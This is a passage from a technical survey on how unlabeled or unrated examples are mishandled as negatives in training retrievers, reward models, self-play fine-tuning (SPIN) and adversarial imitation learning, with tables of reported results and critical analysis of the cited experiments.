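Adding unfiltered hard negatives made the retriever worse. Cutting the training batch, which supplies the random negatives, from 4,096 questions to 64 did about as much harm, lowering the score to 26.9, according to the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022).

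The filter was a *cross-encoder*, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and passage together. Qu and colleagues kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1. They had trained the cross-encoder by treating unmarked passages, drawn at random from the top 1,000 results, as negatives. It could still find many of the false negatives, probably because most of those 1,000 passages were irrelevant. It filtered out a larger share of the highest-ranked passages.

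Some of the unmarked passages are better than the marked one. For 5,112 of the 6,980 questions in MS MARCO's development set, a ranking system put a different passage first. Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare that passage with the marked one, and the workers preferred the system's choice for 2,996 questions, or 59%. For the other 1,868 questions, the system ranked the marked passage first, so workers compared it with the second-ranked passage and preferred the latter 640 times. Overall, workers preferred the alternative in 52% of comparisons. Training pairs with the marked passage as the winner and this alternative as the loser would therefore be wrong about half the time.

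The same gap affects evaluation. A retriever that always put the marked passage first would get a perfect score, but when its first result differed from the real system's, people would prefer the real system's more than half the time. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that real improvements may no longer show up on the leaderboard.

However, *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) reports that models trained on these sparse labels still seem to benefit when evaluated on much fuller relevance judgments. It compares the labels to click logs because the labels contain no negatives and often only one positive per question.

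### Why hard negatives do more damage

The number of false labels is only part of the problem. When training picks negatives because they look good, it also changes what the model learns. As shown earlier, a comparison loss learns the log ratio of a text's densities among the winners and the losers. If a sampler picks some unlabeled texts more often than others, in proportion to $m(x,a)$, the learned score becomes

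$$r(x,a) = \log\frac{g(x,a)}{1-g(x,a)} - \log m(x,a) + \text{constant}(x).$$

$g$ is again the chance that the text has a positive label. Uniform sampling keeps $m$ constant, which preserves the ranking if good texts are equally likely to get labels. Hard-negative sampling gives good texts a larger $m$, which lowers the scores that should be highest.

If two texts have a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of being good, and one good text in five has a label, their values of $g$ are 0.18 and 0.02, and the corresponding odds differ by a factor of about 11. If the sampler picks the better text as a negative more than 11 times as often as the worse one, the model learns to rank them in the wrong order. A sampler that takes negatives only from the top of a ranking can easily exceed that ratio.

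Yang and colleagues' method instead makes $m$ smaller for examples that look positive. This raises their scores, which helps explain why the method recovered so many hidden positives. For preference data, the formula implies that developers should be wary of using a reward model to select high-scoring unrated responses as the rejected side of a pair. Those responses are informative negatives only if someone has checked that they are worse.

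### Relabeling false negatives with language models

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models for this checking on seven retrieval datasets with 680,000 training examples. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, compared each question's hard negatives with its marked passages. The larger GPT-4o then rechecked every example where GPT-4o-mini had found a false negative.

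The share of examples with at least one false negative varied widely between datasets. According to the published counts, GPT-4o found false negatives in 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO examples, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. The share was 33% for Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and about 3% for a dataset of scientific papers. Most affected examples had only one or two false negatives, and MS MARCO questions had about 25 hard negatives each, so false negatives were a much smaller share of the negatives than the 70% that Qu and colleagues found at the very top of the ranking.

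Thakur and colleagues then trained retrievers on the original data and on three repaired versions. BEIR and AIR-Bench are collections of search tests. Their scores, from 0 to 1, measure the quality of the top ten results. E5 is a small retriever with 110 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B is a language model about 70 times larger.

| Training data | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
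|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Affected examples discarded | 0.506 | 0.364 | not tested | not tested |
| False negatives removed | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| False negatives relabeled as positive | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional positives. Removing the false negatives accounted for less than half of the gain for E5 and none of it for Qwen2.5-7B. When only a few of the negatives are wrong, counting unjudged passages as bad apparently does little direct harm, but it wastes good examples. Discarding every affected example lowered the scores slightly, probably because this removes most of MS MARCO along with the errors.

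The gains were largest on kinds of search that the training data didn't cover. On seven such BEIR datasets, relabeling raised E5's score from 0.425 to 0.445. It also raised the score of a reranker, which reorders a retriever's results, from 0.575 to 0.583 over all of BEIR. Thakur and colleagues suggest that rerankers may be less sensitive to false negatives than retrievers.

The relabeling was far from perfect. On 670 question-passage pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32, and relabeling with it alone gave smaller gains. Given a question about which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o wrongly accepted a passage about a third magazine that was about food.

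A judge trained on the same incomplete labels may miss the same relevant passages. Thakur and colleagues tested six existing rerankers on the false negatives that GPT-4o had found. The best identified only 53% on a set of financial questions and 64% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. They suspect this is because the rerankers' own training data contained false negatives, a weakness shared by filters like Qu and colleagues' cross-encoder.

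Open models can now do the relabeling, but the number of hidden positives they find varies by model. In *ARHN* (2026), Qwen3-8B relabeled an average of 3.1 negatives per question as positive, while the larger Qwen3-32B relabeled 1.6. The paper attributes the higher count to mistakes by the weaker model, such as accepting passages that are only partly relevant. A developer who uses a model to estimate the share of hidden positives therefore needs to check a random sample of its decisions by hand, because a weaker model can nearly double the estimate.

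## Do reward models improve when unrated responses are treated as unlabeled?

Reward models improved in the most direct test so far, but the feedback was simulated, and the measure depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM, their method for learning from actions such as copying a response into a document. They start from the feedback model described earlier, in which users copy a response only if they both like it and are inclined to act.

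### Four hidden groups

These two conditions divide all responses into four groups, and only one group leaves a signal in the log.

| | User is inclined to act | User is not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the response | Copies it | No signal |
| User dislikes the response | No signal | No signal |

An earlier version of the paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference*, gives an example of each. Someone who asks for a list of the planets copies a correct list but not one that leaves out Earth. Someone who feels overwhelmed at work closes the chat satisfied after getting a breathing exercise, or annoyed after being told to work harder. The last three cases look the same in the log because the user copies nothing.

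ImplicitRM estimates how likely an unrated response is to belong to each of the three silent groups. Let $\hat q$ be the estimated chance that the user likes the response and $\hat e$ the estimated chance that the user is inclined to act. By Bayes' rule, the weights are

$$w_{\text{liked, no action}} = \frac{\hat q(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat q\hat e}, \qquad w_{\text{disliked, would have acted}} = \frac{(1-\hat q)\hat e}{1-\hat q\hat e}, \qquad w_{\text{disliked, no action}} = \frac{(1-\hat q)(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat q\hat e}.$$

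The denominator is the chance that a response gets no copy. (The published formulas also add a small constant to each group.) If the estimated quality is 0.6 and the estimated propensity is 0.3, the denominator is 0.82 and the weights are 51%, 15% and 34%, so the unrated response counts as 51% good.

Two small networks on top of a frozen language model produce the estimates. Each training step has three parts:

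1. Predict $\hat q$ and $\hat e$ for a batch of responses and compute the weights.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the quality network. A copied response counts as good, and the unrated response in the example counts as 51% good and 49% bad.
3. Update the propensity network. A copied response counts as "acted", and the unrated response counts as 15% "acted" and 85% "did not act".

This resembles the alternating procedure of Bekker and colleagues, but their propensity model used only a few chosen attributes, while both of ImplicitRM's networks use the full representation of the prompt and response.

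### Results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues used three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses with helpfulness scores, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's overall scores for responses to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues with ratings of how severe any harm is. They split each dataset at its median score into good and bad, then hid some of the good labels in the training data but none in the test data.

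The main measure was $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the true labels. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for every response scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated counted as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| BPR (pairs of rated and unrated) | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
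| uPU | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| nnPU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| LaGAM (a newer PU method) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| SelectMix (a method for wrong labels) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, nnPU, the non-negative PU method from 2017, achieved about 85% of ImplicitRM's improvement over counting unrated responses as bad. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it achieved 40%.

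Plain propensity weighting scored below the simple method on HelpSteer. The weighting method needs responses known to be bad, so Wang and colleagues adapted it by counting unrated responses as bad. This keeps the false labels and adds noise from large weights.

A larger language model did not make up for the false labels created by counting unrated responses as bad. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this approach gave an $R^2$ of 0.48 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.61 with the 32-billion-parameter version, while ImplicitRM reached 0.75 with the smaller model.

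### How much of the gain is a change of scale?

$R^2$ penalizes a model whose scores are too low even if their order is perfect. Suppose half of the test responses are good, users rated half of the good training responses, and a model can tell good from bad without error. If unrated responses are labeled bad in training, the model learns to give good responses a score of 0.5 and bad ones a score of 0. Its mean squared error is 0.125 and the variance of the test labels is 0.25, so its $R^2$ is 0.5, although its AUC is 1. Dividing every score by 0.5 would raise $R^2$ to 1 without changing the order of any two responses.

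The comparison leaves out this division by the label frequency, the simplest correction that Elkan and Noto proposed. It also puts BPR at a disadvantage, because BPR's scores have no natural zero and $R^2$ is a poor measure of ranking quality.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of good responses that users rated. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over counting unrated responses as bad shrank from about 0.65 when 10% of good responses were rated to about 0.10 when 90% were. As they explain, there are fewer false labels when more good responses are rated, but the change of scale alone would produce the same pattern. In the example with a perfect model, counting unrated responses as bad gives an $R^2$ of −0.62 at 10% and 0.98 at 90%. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of responses, so an AUC for each method would show how much ImplicitRM would help there, which these results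 don't.

### The ablations

Wang and colleagues removed parts of ImplicitRM to find out which ones matter.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated counted as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ImplicitRM without the "liked, no action" group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM with a frozen propensity network | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

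The first two rows should be almost identical. Without the "liked, no action" group, every unrated response falls into one of the two "disliked" groups, so the quality network trains on copied responses as good and all others as bad. This is the same loss as counting unrated responses as bad. Yet the two versions differ by 0.13 on HelpSteer, 0.30 on UltraFeedback and 0.13 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Something other than the loss must explain these differences, which make up 56% to 80% of ImplicitRM's full lead over the simple method. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, they are also several times larger than ImplicitRM's lead over nnPU. The training settings may be one cause. ImplicitRM did best at a learning rate of 0.000005, the lowest value tested, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* gives a tuning range that starts at 0.0001. If the ablated version used settings chosen for ImplicitRM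 and the simple method did not, better tuning of the simple method might remove much of the gap.

The version with a frozen propensity network also did worse than the full method. Wang and colleagues conclude that propensities differ between responses, but their simulation contradicts this. According to the paper's appendix, simulated users act on every good response and on half of the bad ones. An action on a bad response leaves no signal, so at first every good response has a positive label and no bad one does. Wang and colleagues then hide positive labels at random until the chosen share remains, so every good response has the same chance of being rated.

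A simpler explanation is that the frozen network gave wrong propensities. With a fixed $\hat e$, training moves $\hat q$ towards the probability that a response is copied, divided by $\hat e$. If Wang and colleagues froze the network before training it, $\hat e$ was arbitrary, so the quality estimates had the wrong scale. A fairer comparison would have used a single trained propensity shared by all responses.

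The experiment therefore satisfies the assumption that ratings are missing completely at random, which is the easy case. It does not test the harder case for which Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM, where users copy factual answers more readily than equally good conversational ones.

### What separates quality from propensity?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss for the quality network is unbiased if the group weights equal the true probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the true quality and propensity, which the method has to learn.

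Suppose users copy 18% of responses of a certain kind. If the estimates are 0.6 for quality and 0.3 for propensity, copied responses count as fully good and unrated ones as 51% good. The average label is $0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.51 = 0.60$, which matches the quality network's prediction, so training leaves it unchanged. If the estimates are instead 0.3 for quality and 0.6 for propensity, each unrated response counts as 15% good, and the average label is $0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.15 = 0.30$. This also matches the network's prediction, so training leaves that estimate unchanged too.

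This is because, apart from the small constant, each gradient update is the same as the update for an ordinary classifier whose predicted chance of a copy is $\hat q \hat e$. ImplicitRM therefore fits the product of quality and propensity, which, as shown earlier, is all that a log of approvals determines.

The design of the two networks doesn't resolve the ambiguity. They have the same inputs, the same layers and mirror-image losses, so exchanging their roles leaves the total loss unchanged. Random starting values can make the networks differ but don't favor the correct assignment. Choosing settings on a validation set with true labels could favor it, but a developer with only a log of copies has no such set.

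ImplicitRM could still score well without separating quality from propensity at all. If both networks start with similar predictions, they get similar updates, and each may end up near the square root of the chance of a copy. In the earlier example with a perfect model, good responses have a 0.5 chance of a rating. Predicting the square root, 0.71, instead of 0.5 raises $R^2$ from 0.5 to 0.83. Whether this happened is uncertain, but one could check by comparing the propensity network's predictions with the simulated propensities.

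Taking the square root of the scores also keeps their order, which is harmless when all good responses are equally likely to get a rating. But the terse bug fix has a 0.08 chance of being rated, and the friendly explanation has a 0.12 chance. The square roots are 0.28 and 0.35, so the friendly explanation still ranks higher even though it is the worse response.

### Effects on a trained policy

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). This reinforcement-learning method samples several responses to each prompt, here four, and reinforces those with above-average rewards. After 20 training steps, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged what share of the policies' responses to harmful requests from three collections was safe.

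| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Unrated counted as bad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | SelectMix | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | ImplicitRM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Unrated counted as bad | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, 4B | SelectMix | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3, 4B | ImplicitRM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

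These results are in one way better evidence than $R^2$, because GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which cancels a pure change of scale. ImplicitRM's rewards therefore probably differed from the simple method's in some way more useful than a change of scale, although the unexplained difference in the ablations could also have contributed to the results.

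The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would score 1. The three collections don't measure whether the policies still answered harmless requests. The comparison also has no scores from before training, so it doesn't show whether counting unrated responses as bad made the policies more or less safe.

With real logs, a method that fits only users' reactions might even penalize correct refusals and push a policy away from them, because users of Meta's chatbot seldom approve of refusals. The simulation did not capture this because it gave every safe response, including refusals, the same chance of approval.

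### Methods for wrong labels

Counting unrated responses as bad mislabels the good ones, so methods for noisy labels might help. Researchers including some of the ImplicitRM team published two such methods in 2026. *CausalRM*, a related proposal by Wang, Pan and colleagues, aims to learn reward models from "observational user feedback" instead of judgments collected from annotators under controlled conditions.

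Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced SelectiveRM in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. It matches each labeled response to model predictions for similar responses, and penalizes a match if the texts differ or if the label disagrees with the prediction. It only has to match a set share of the data, so it leaves out the cases with the largest penalties, which are often wrong labels. The best share to keep was roughly 1 minus the noise rate.

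On data with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are not directly comparable with ImplicitRM's, partly because the two papers use different cutoffs between good and bad scores.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar responses better than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. Rare ratings create such a pattern. In the 1,000-response example, users rate one good response in five, so about 80% of the responses similar to a good one are labeled "bad". A good response with the correct label then differs from most similar responses, so the filter may discard it. The method seems suitable only if users rate most good responses.

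Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, took a different approach. They estimate two error rates for each response: $\mu$, the chance that a good response has the label "bad", and $\nu$, the chance that a bad one has the label "good". If only good responses get ratings and unrated ones count as bad, then $\nu = 0$ and $\mu = 1-e$, where $e$ is the propensity. CleanRM's corrected loss for a rated response becomes

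$$\frac{\ell(f) - \mu\,\ell(-f)}{1-\mu} = \frac{1}{e}\,\ell(f) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\ell(-f),$$

and its loss for an unrated response is $\ell(-f)$. This is the same propensity-weighted loss that corrects for uneven rating in PU learning.

The important difference from ImplicitRM is that Pan and colleagues use some correct labels to estimate the error rates, which they state are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". They keep correct labels for 5% of the training data and train a network to predict the error rates so that the corrected noisy labels match the correct labels of similar responses.

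Their simulation is also more demanding than ImplicitRM's, because the error rates differ between responses.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels taken as correct | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef (best other method with correct labels) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
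| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Replacing the individual error rates with a single one removed much of the gain, especially on HelpSteer. This supports estimating the rates separately for each response, but the single rate also forced $\mu$ and $\nu$ to be equal, so the ablation tests two simplifications at once.

CleanRM needed few correct labels. On UltraFeedback, with 20% of labels flipped, its $R^2$ stayed above 0.47 when Pan and colleagues used only a fifth of the correct labels, or about 1% of the training data. But they did not compare CleanRM with the simplest alternative, training only on the correct labels. The full set of correct labels is about 5% of the training data, or between about 1,400 and 5,900 labels depending on the dataset. The frozen backbone was already a reward model, so a small network on top of it might learn a lot from those labels alone. Without this baseline,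 it is unclear how much the noisy feedback adds.

### Evidence from real logs

Researchers training reward models on real feedback have so far mostly discarded unrated responses or counted them as bad. Peng and colleagues classified users' follow-up messages in WildChat and discarded most responses whose follow-ups expressed no clear opinion. This seems reasonable, since 86% of these follow-ups in a hand-checked sample were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

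The researchers recovered 12,310 unrated responses as positive examples, which enlarged the positive set by 29%. They chose responses where a follow-up within two turns was positive and on a similar topic. In a check of 20 cases, 90% supported this choice, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 70% to 99%.

Adding these pseudo-labels raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.3% on chat and from 73.6% to 75.6% on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 90.4% on prompts that call for a refusal, but fell from 77.5% to 72.0% on harmless prompts that can look sensitive. Part of the safety gain was therefore a shift towards preferring refusals.

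Peng and colleagues discarded the rest and still got a competitive result on one benchmark. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers over longer or better-formatted ones, their larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, however, their model scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional one. WildChat users write many complaints, so Peng and colleagues had real negative examples and did not have to construct them from missing feedback.

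Meta's heart reactions don't record complaints, so Han and colleagues used responses without a heart as bad examples. They raised the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%. This resampling adds nearly the same amount to every log-odds score, so it shifts the scores without changing their order. They didn't compare the resulting model with one that treated responses without a heart as unlabeled.

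ImplicitRM might have little effect on each response in such a log. If 80% of responses are good, users react to about one good response in 800, whereas the lowest rate in ImplicitRM's tests was one in ten. At Meta's rate, an unrated response with an estimated quality of 0.6 counts as 59.97% good, almost exactly what the network already predicts. The method would have to learn from tiny corrections spread over about a thousand unrated responses for every heart. A developer could test whether this works better than counting unrated responses as bad by training a reward model each way on the same log and comparing the two on randomly chosen responses that people have judged.

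## Is it safe to use a model's own samples as the rejected side?

Some training programs pair a trusted answer with the model's own unchecked sample and label the sample as rejected. Whether this is safe depends on how good the samples are and whether the model is meant to match the trusted answers or surpass them.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a method called SPIN on this idea. It needs only prompts with reference answers. Each round has three steps:

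1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $a'$ to every prompt.
2. Training treats the reference answer $a^*$ as the winner and $a'$ as the loser.
3. The new model replaces $\pi_t$, and the next round starts with fresh samples.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)}{\pi_t(a^*\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid x)}{\pi_t(a'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

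This is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the frozen reference. The preference label depends only on where each text came from.

Chen and colleagues proved that training has nothing left to gain once the model's samples have the same distribution as the reference answers. Write $\Delta$ for the difference inside the sigmoid. If $a^*$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one distribution, the average of $\Delta$ is zero whatever the new policy is. Because the loss is convex, its average is at least its value at the average difference:

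$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(\Delta)] \ge -\log\sigma(0) = \log 2.$$

The unchanged policy has $\Delta = 0$ on every pair and reaches this minimum. Many of the rejected samples may be excellent, but equally good texts appear just as often on the chosen side, so the false labels cancel out.

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI models, and reused 50,000 of those prompts and answers. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four rounds, and the gain per round shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19. Another pass of ordinary imitation lowered the score to 57.23. DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 gave 61.31. The model and benchmarks are old, but the results show that a model's own samples can be useful as negatives even after imitation has stopped helping.

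When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model invented precise percentages. The reference answer was that the model had no current data and that buses had historically been the most popular choice. Rejecting the sample was right in this case. But the same training would also reject the real figures if a later model gave them, and would teach that model to claim ignorance.

### Instability in later rounds

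Two follow-up papers found that SPIN's scores can fall after a few rounds. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for five rounds and tested it on ten benchmarks. With SPIN, the average score rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33 in the third round, then fell to 48.57. With their own method, SPACE, it rose in every round and reached 52.43. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a similar model's score rose from 38.56 to 41.14 with SPIN and then fell to 40.62, while a method called T-SPIN reached 43.47.

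SPACE still counts every sample as bad, but it scores reference answers and samples separately. This matters because SPIN can widen the gap between a reference answer and a sample while making both less likely. Wang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the reference answers fell under SPIN but rose under SPACE. With equal numbers of reference answers and samples, SPACE's loss is the BCO loss with the previous round's model as the frozen copy, the threshold $\delta$ at zero, $\beta = 1$ and no prompt weights.

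T-SPIN adds a third answer, sampled from the model before the first round of training. The loss ranks the reference answer above the current model's sample and, with a weight of 0.1, ranks the current sample above the original model's. T-SPIN also compares log-probabilities directly, without measuring them against a frozen copy of the model. The second ranking also assumes, without checking, that the current sample is better than the original, but both may be correct.

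Both papers attribute SPIN's instability to a loss that becomes constant when the samples equal the references, so that any policy is optimal. That is true if the two texts are identical word for word, which is rare for long answers. If the texts differ but come from the same distribution, the convexity argument above gives a single best policy, the current one. T-SPIN's own ablation also casts doubt on this explanation, because the method without the third answer should have the same flaw as SPIN, yet its average ended at its highest value, 41.79.

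A likelier cause is overshooting. Chen and colleagues showed that the exact solution of each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x) \propto \pi_t(a\mid x)\left(\frac{p^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p^*$ is the distribution of reference answers. It follows that each round multiplies the log-ratio between the model and the reference by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. With $\beta = 1$ the model reaches the reference distribution in one round. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that they used in the early rounds, the factor is −9, so the exact solution lands nine times as far away on the other side.

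Suppose the reference answers cite a source 80% of the time and the model does so 60% of the time. The exact solution at $\beta = 0.1$ cites a source over 99.99% of the time, and the next round cuts that to almost zero. Real training takes small steps and stops well before the exact solution, which hides most of this swing. Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 5 in their last round, where the factor is a mild 0.8. SPACE effectively fixes $\beta$ at 1, which may explain part of its stability.

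Chance may also explain some of the decline. In the SPACE comparison, SPIN's score on grade-school mathematics went from 38.3 to 32.9, then 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7, and swings of that size can move a ten-test average by half a point.

### Samples as good as the reference

Stabilizing SPIN doesn't change its target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the trained model. SPACE and T-SPIN have the same limitation, because both train toward a fixed set of answers.

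Suppose 90% of the reference answers are good, and a sample's quality is independent of its reference's quality. The next table shows how often each side of a pair is better if every answer is either good or bad.

| Share of samples that are good | Reference better | Sample better | Both good or both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| 60% | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
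| 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |

With a weak model, correct labels outnumber reversed ones by 21 to 1, where a reversed label marks the worse answer as preferred. When 90% of the model's answers are good, the two kinds of label are equally common, so the pairs give no net information about quality. Most of them contrast two good answers, so the model mainly learns the length, tone and phrasing of the reference texts. At 95%, reversed labels outnumber correct ones, and the exact solution at $\beta = 1$ lowers the share of good answers back to 90%.

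Training a model to prefer reference answers over its own samples can still help when the two are equal in average quality, if the model is better on some prompts and worse on others. Training would then improve the model on prompts where its samples are worse than the reference answers, and make it worse on prompts where they are better. A single average can hide both effects. In the T-SPIN experiment, 88% of the total gain over ten benchmarks came from instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

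A developer who wants to surpass the reference needs judgments of individual answers. After SPIN's fourth round, Chen and colleagues trained the model with DPO on the GPT-4 judgments, and its average score rose from 63.16 to 64.05. Most of the gain came from tests of truthfulness and commonsense reasoning, while the mathematics score fell by a point. This is modest evidence that the judged pairs contained information that self-play had not supplied.

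### Imitation learning in robotics

Robotics researchers met this problem several years earlier. In *adversarial imitation*, a classifier $D(s)$ learns to tell the situations in an expert's demonstrations from those that a learning agent reaches. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. The classifier minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s))],$$

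and the agent receives the reward $-\log(1-D(s))$, which is high when its behavior looks like the expert's. Classifier and agent train in alternation.

Early in training, the agent fails at almost everything, so labeling its attempts as failures is nearly always correct. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) explain that as the agent improves, it completes the task in many of its attempts, but the classifier must still separate those attempts from the expert's. The classifier therefore relies on irrelevant details of the images, such as lighting, and gives competent behavior a low reward.

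Their correction treats the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. The classifier now learns to separate success from failure by minimizing the non-negative risk of Kiryo and colleagues, with the demonstrations as the known positives, the agent's attempts as the unlabeled data, and $\alpha$ as the share of successes among those attempts.

Xu and Denil tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The classifiers worked from images. All methods came close to the expert on walking. On lifting, plain GAIL learned nothing. GAIL with heavy data augmentation did better, and the corrected method learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the corrected method did much better than augmented GAIL but still worse than the expert.

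They also checked the classifiers on successful expert demonstrations kept out of training. As the agent improved at lifting, GAIL's classifier accepted fewer and fewer of these because it had memorized its training demonstrations. The corrected classifier continued to accept all of them, rejected nearly all recorded failures, and accepted more of the agent's attempts as the agent improved.

Xu and Denil point out that the share of successes rises during training, but they kept $\alpha$ fixed. A value of 0.5 worked best on lifting. Lower values led the classifier to label every attempt a failure, and higher values led it to label every attempt a success. By the formula for a wrong class prior, 0.5 is five times too high when 10% of attempts succeed. When 90% succeed, it gives an attempt that certainly succeeded a score of only 0.56. The method still worked, which suggests that much of the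 benefit came from preventing the classifier from rejecting every attempt. Xu and Denil similarly describe the loss as a regularizer that makes the classifier accept some share of the attempts without determining which ones.

### Learning from stored attempts

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the correction to a fixed log, with no new attempts during training. Its method, ORIL, learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabeled episodes, uses that reward to score the whole log, and trains a policy on the scored log.

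They had 8,000 episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks. They labeled each successful episode as a demonstration with probability 1/16 and left all other episodes unlabeled. They put the success rate at about 25%, but the 161 to 298 demonstrations per task imply rates between 32% and 60%. Either way, a large share of the unlabeled episodes were hidden positives, meaning successes without a label. The table shows the average total reward per episode for two of the tasks. Each episode has 400 steps, with a reward of 1 for every step in which the task is solved.

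| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, unlabeled counted as bad | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, PU correction (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Fixed rewards of 1 and 0 did much worse than ORIL. Żołna and colleagues closed 74% of that gap on the first task and 49% on the second by training a reward model on the same wrong labels, with data augmentation and only half of the unlabeled episodes. A regularized model can't memorize every label, so it gives high scores to unlabeled successes that resemble demonstrations. The PU correction then added 41 points on the first task and 25 on the second.

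### Evidence for zero reward

Other experiments seem to show that labeling an agent's own behavior as worthless does no harm. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gave every demonstrated action a reward of 1 and every action of the agent a reward of 0, however good it was. On seven simulated tasks, including Atari games and a humanoid robot, this method beat plain imitation and performed about as well as GAIL without needing to train a classifier.

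It works because the same action can appear in both sets. Suppose it makes up a share $p_E$ of the demonstrations and $p_A$ of the agent's behavior. If training draws equally from the two sets, the average reward for the action is

$$\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}.$$

An action that only the agent takes earns 0. When the agent matches the expert, every expert action earns 1/2, so expert behavior still has the higher reward. This requires drawing equally from expert and agent steps. Without equal draws, 1,000 demonstrated steps among 99,000 identical steps by the agent would give an average reward of 0.01. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping when the training loss reaches its minimum. The reward can't favor a better action that the expert never took, because that action has $p_E = 0$ and earns nothing.

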